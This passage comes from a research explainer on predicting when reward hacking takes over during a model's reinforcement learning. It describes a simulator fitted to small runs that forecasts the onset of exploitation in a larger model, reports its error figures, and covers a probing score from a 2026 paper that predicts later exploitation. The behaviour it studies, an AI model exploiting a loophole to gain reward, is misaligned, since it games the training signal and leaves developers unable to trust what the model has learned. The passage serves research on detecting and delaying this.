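Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_t$ strengthens or weakens existing habits, and $b_t$ adds new ones. $A_t$ and $b_t$ both depend on the answers just sampled, and the simulator learns this dependence from completed runs. An exploit on one problem can change $b_t$ for another, so the simulation can reproduce how a habit spreads between problems.

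Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, exploits the loophole 2% of the time and otherwise fails. If training adds 1 to the exploit's log-odds relative to failure, the exploit's share rises to about 5%. If it adds 4, the share rises to about 53%. A steady increase in $\Delta$ can therefore look harmless for a long time before the exploit becomes the most common outcome.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then forecast the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight plans. For each plan, they ran 100 simulations and compared the median onset with that of real runs. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating the onset from five real runs of the same plan gave an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, which shows how much the onset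 varies by chance.

One of the eight plans makes the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were. Both methods had exactly zero error on it, probably because exploitation never reached half the answers, so the researchers counted the last step as the onset. Without that plan, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

The researchers also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orders by hand, picked four with promising forecasts, and trained real models on them. On average, exploitation began almost twice as late as with four standard orders. The ten small reference runs took about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model, so the method saves time only when comparing more than a few plans.

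The reference runs must use the same set of problems and already contain the exploit. The simulator can therefore predict when a known exploit will take over, but not which unknown one will appear.

Developers can also start training and look for warning signs inside the model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score, obtained by probing a partly trained model, that helps predict later exploitation beyond what current behaviour shows. The researchers compared 200 saved versions of models from before the onset of exploitation. In one group with similar current rates of exploitation, the later rate was 5% for versions with low scores, 18% for middling scores and 37% for high scores. A developer could use such a score to stop a run early, but would have to start the run to get it.
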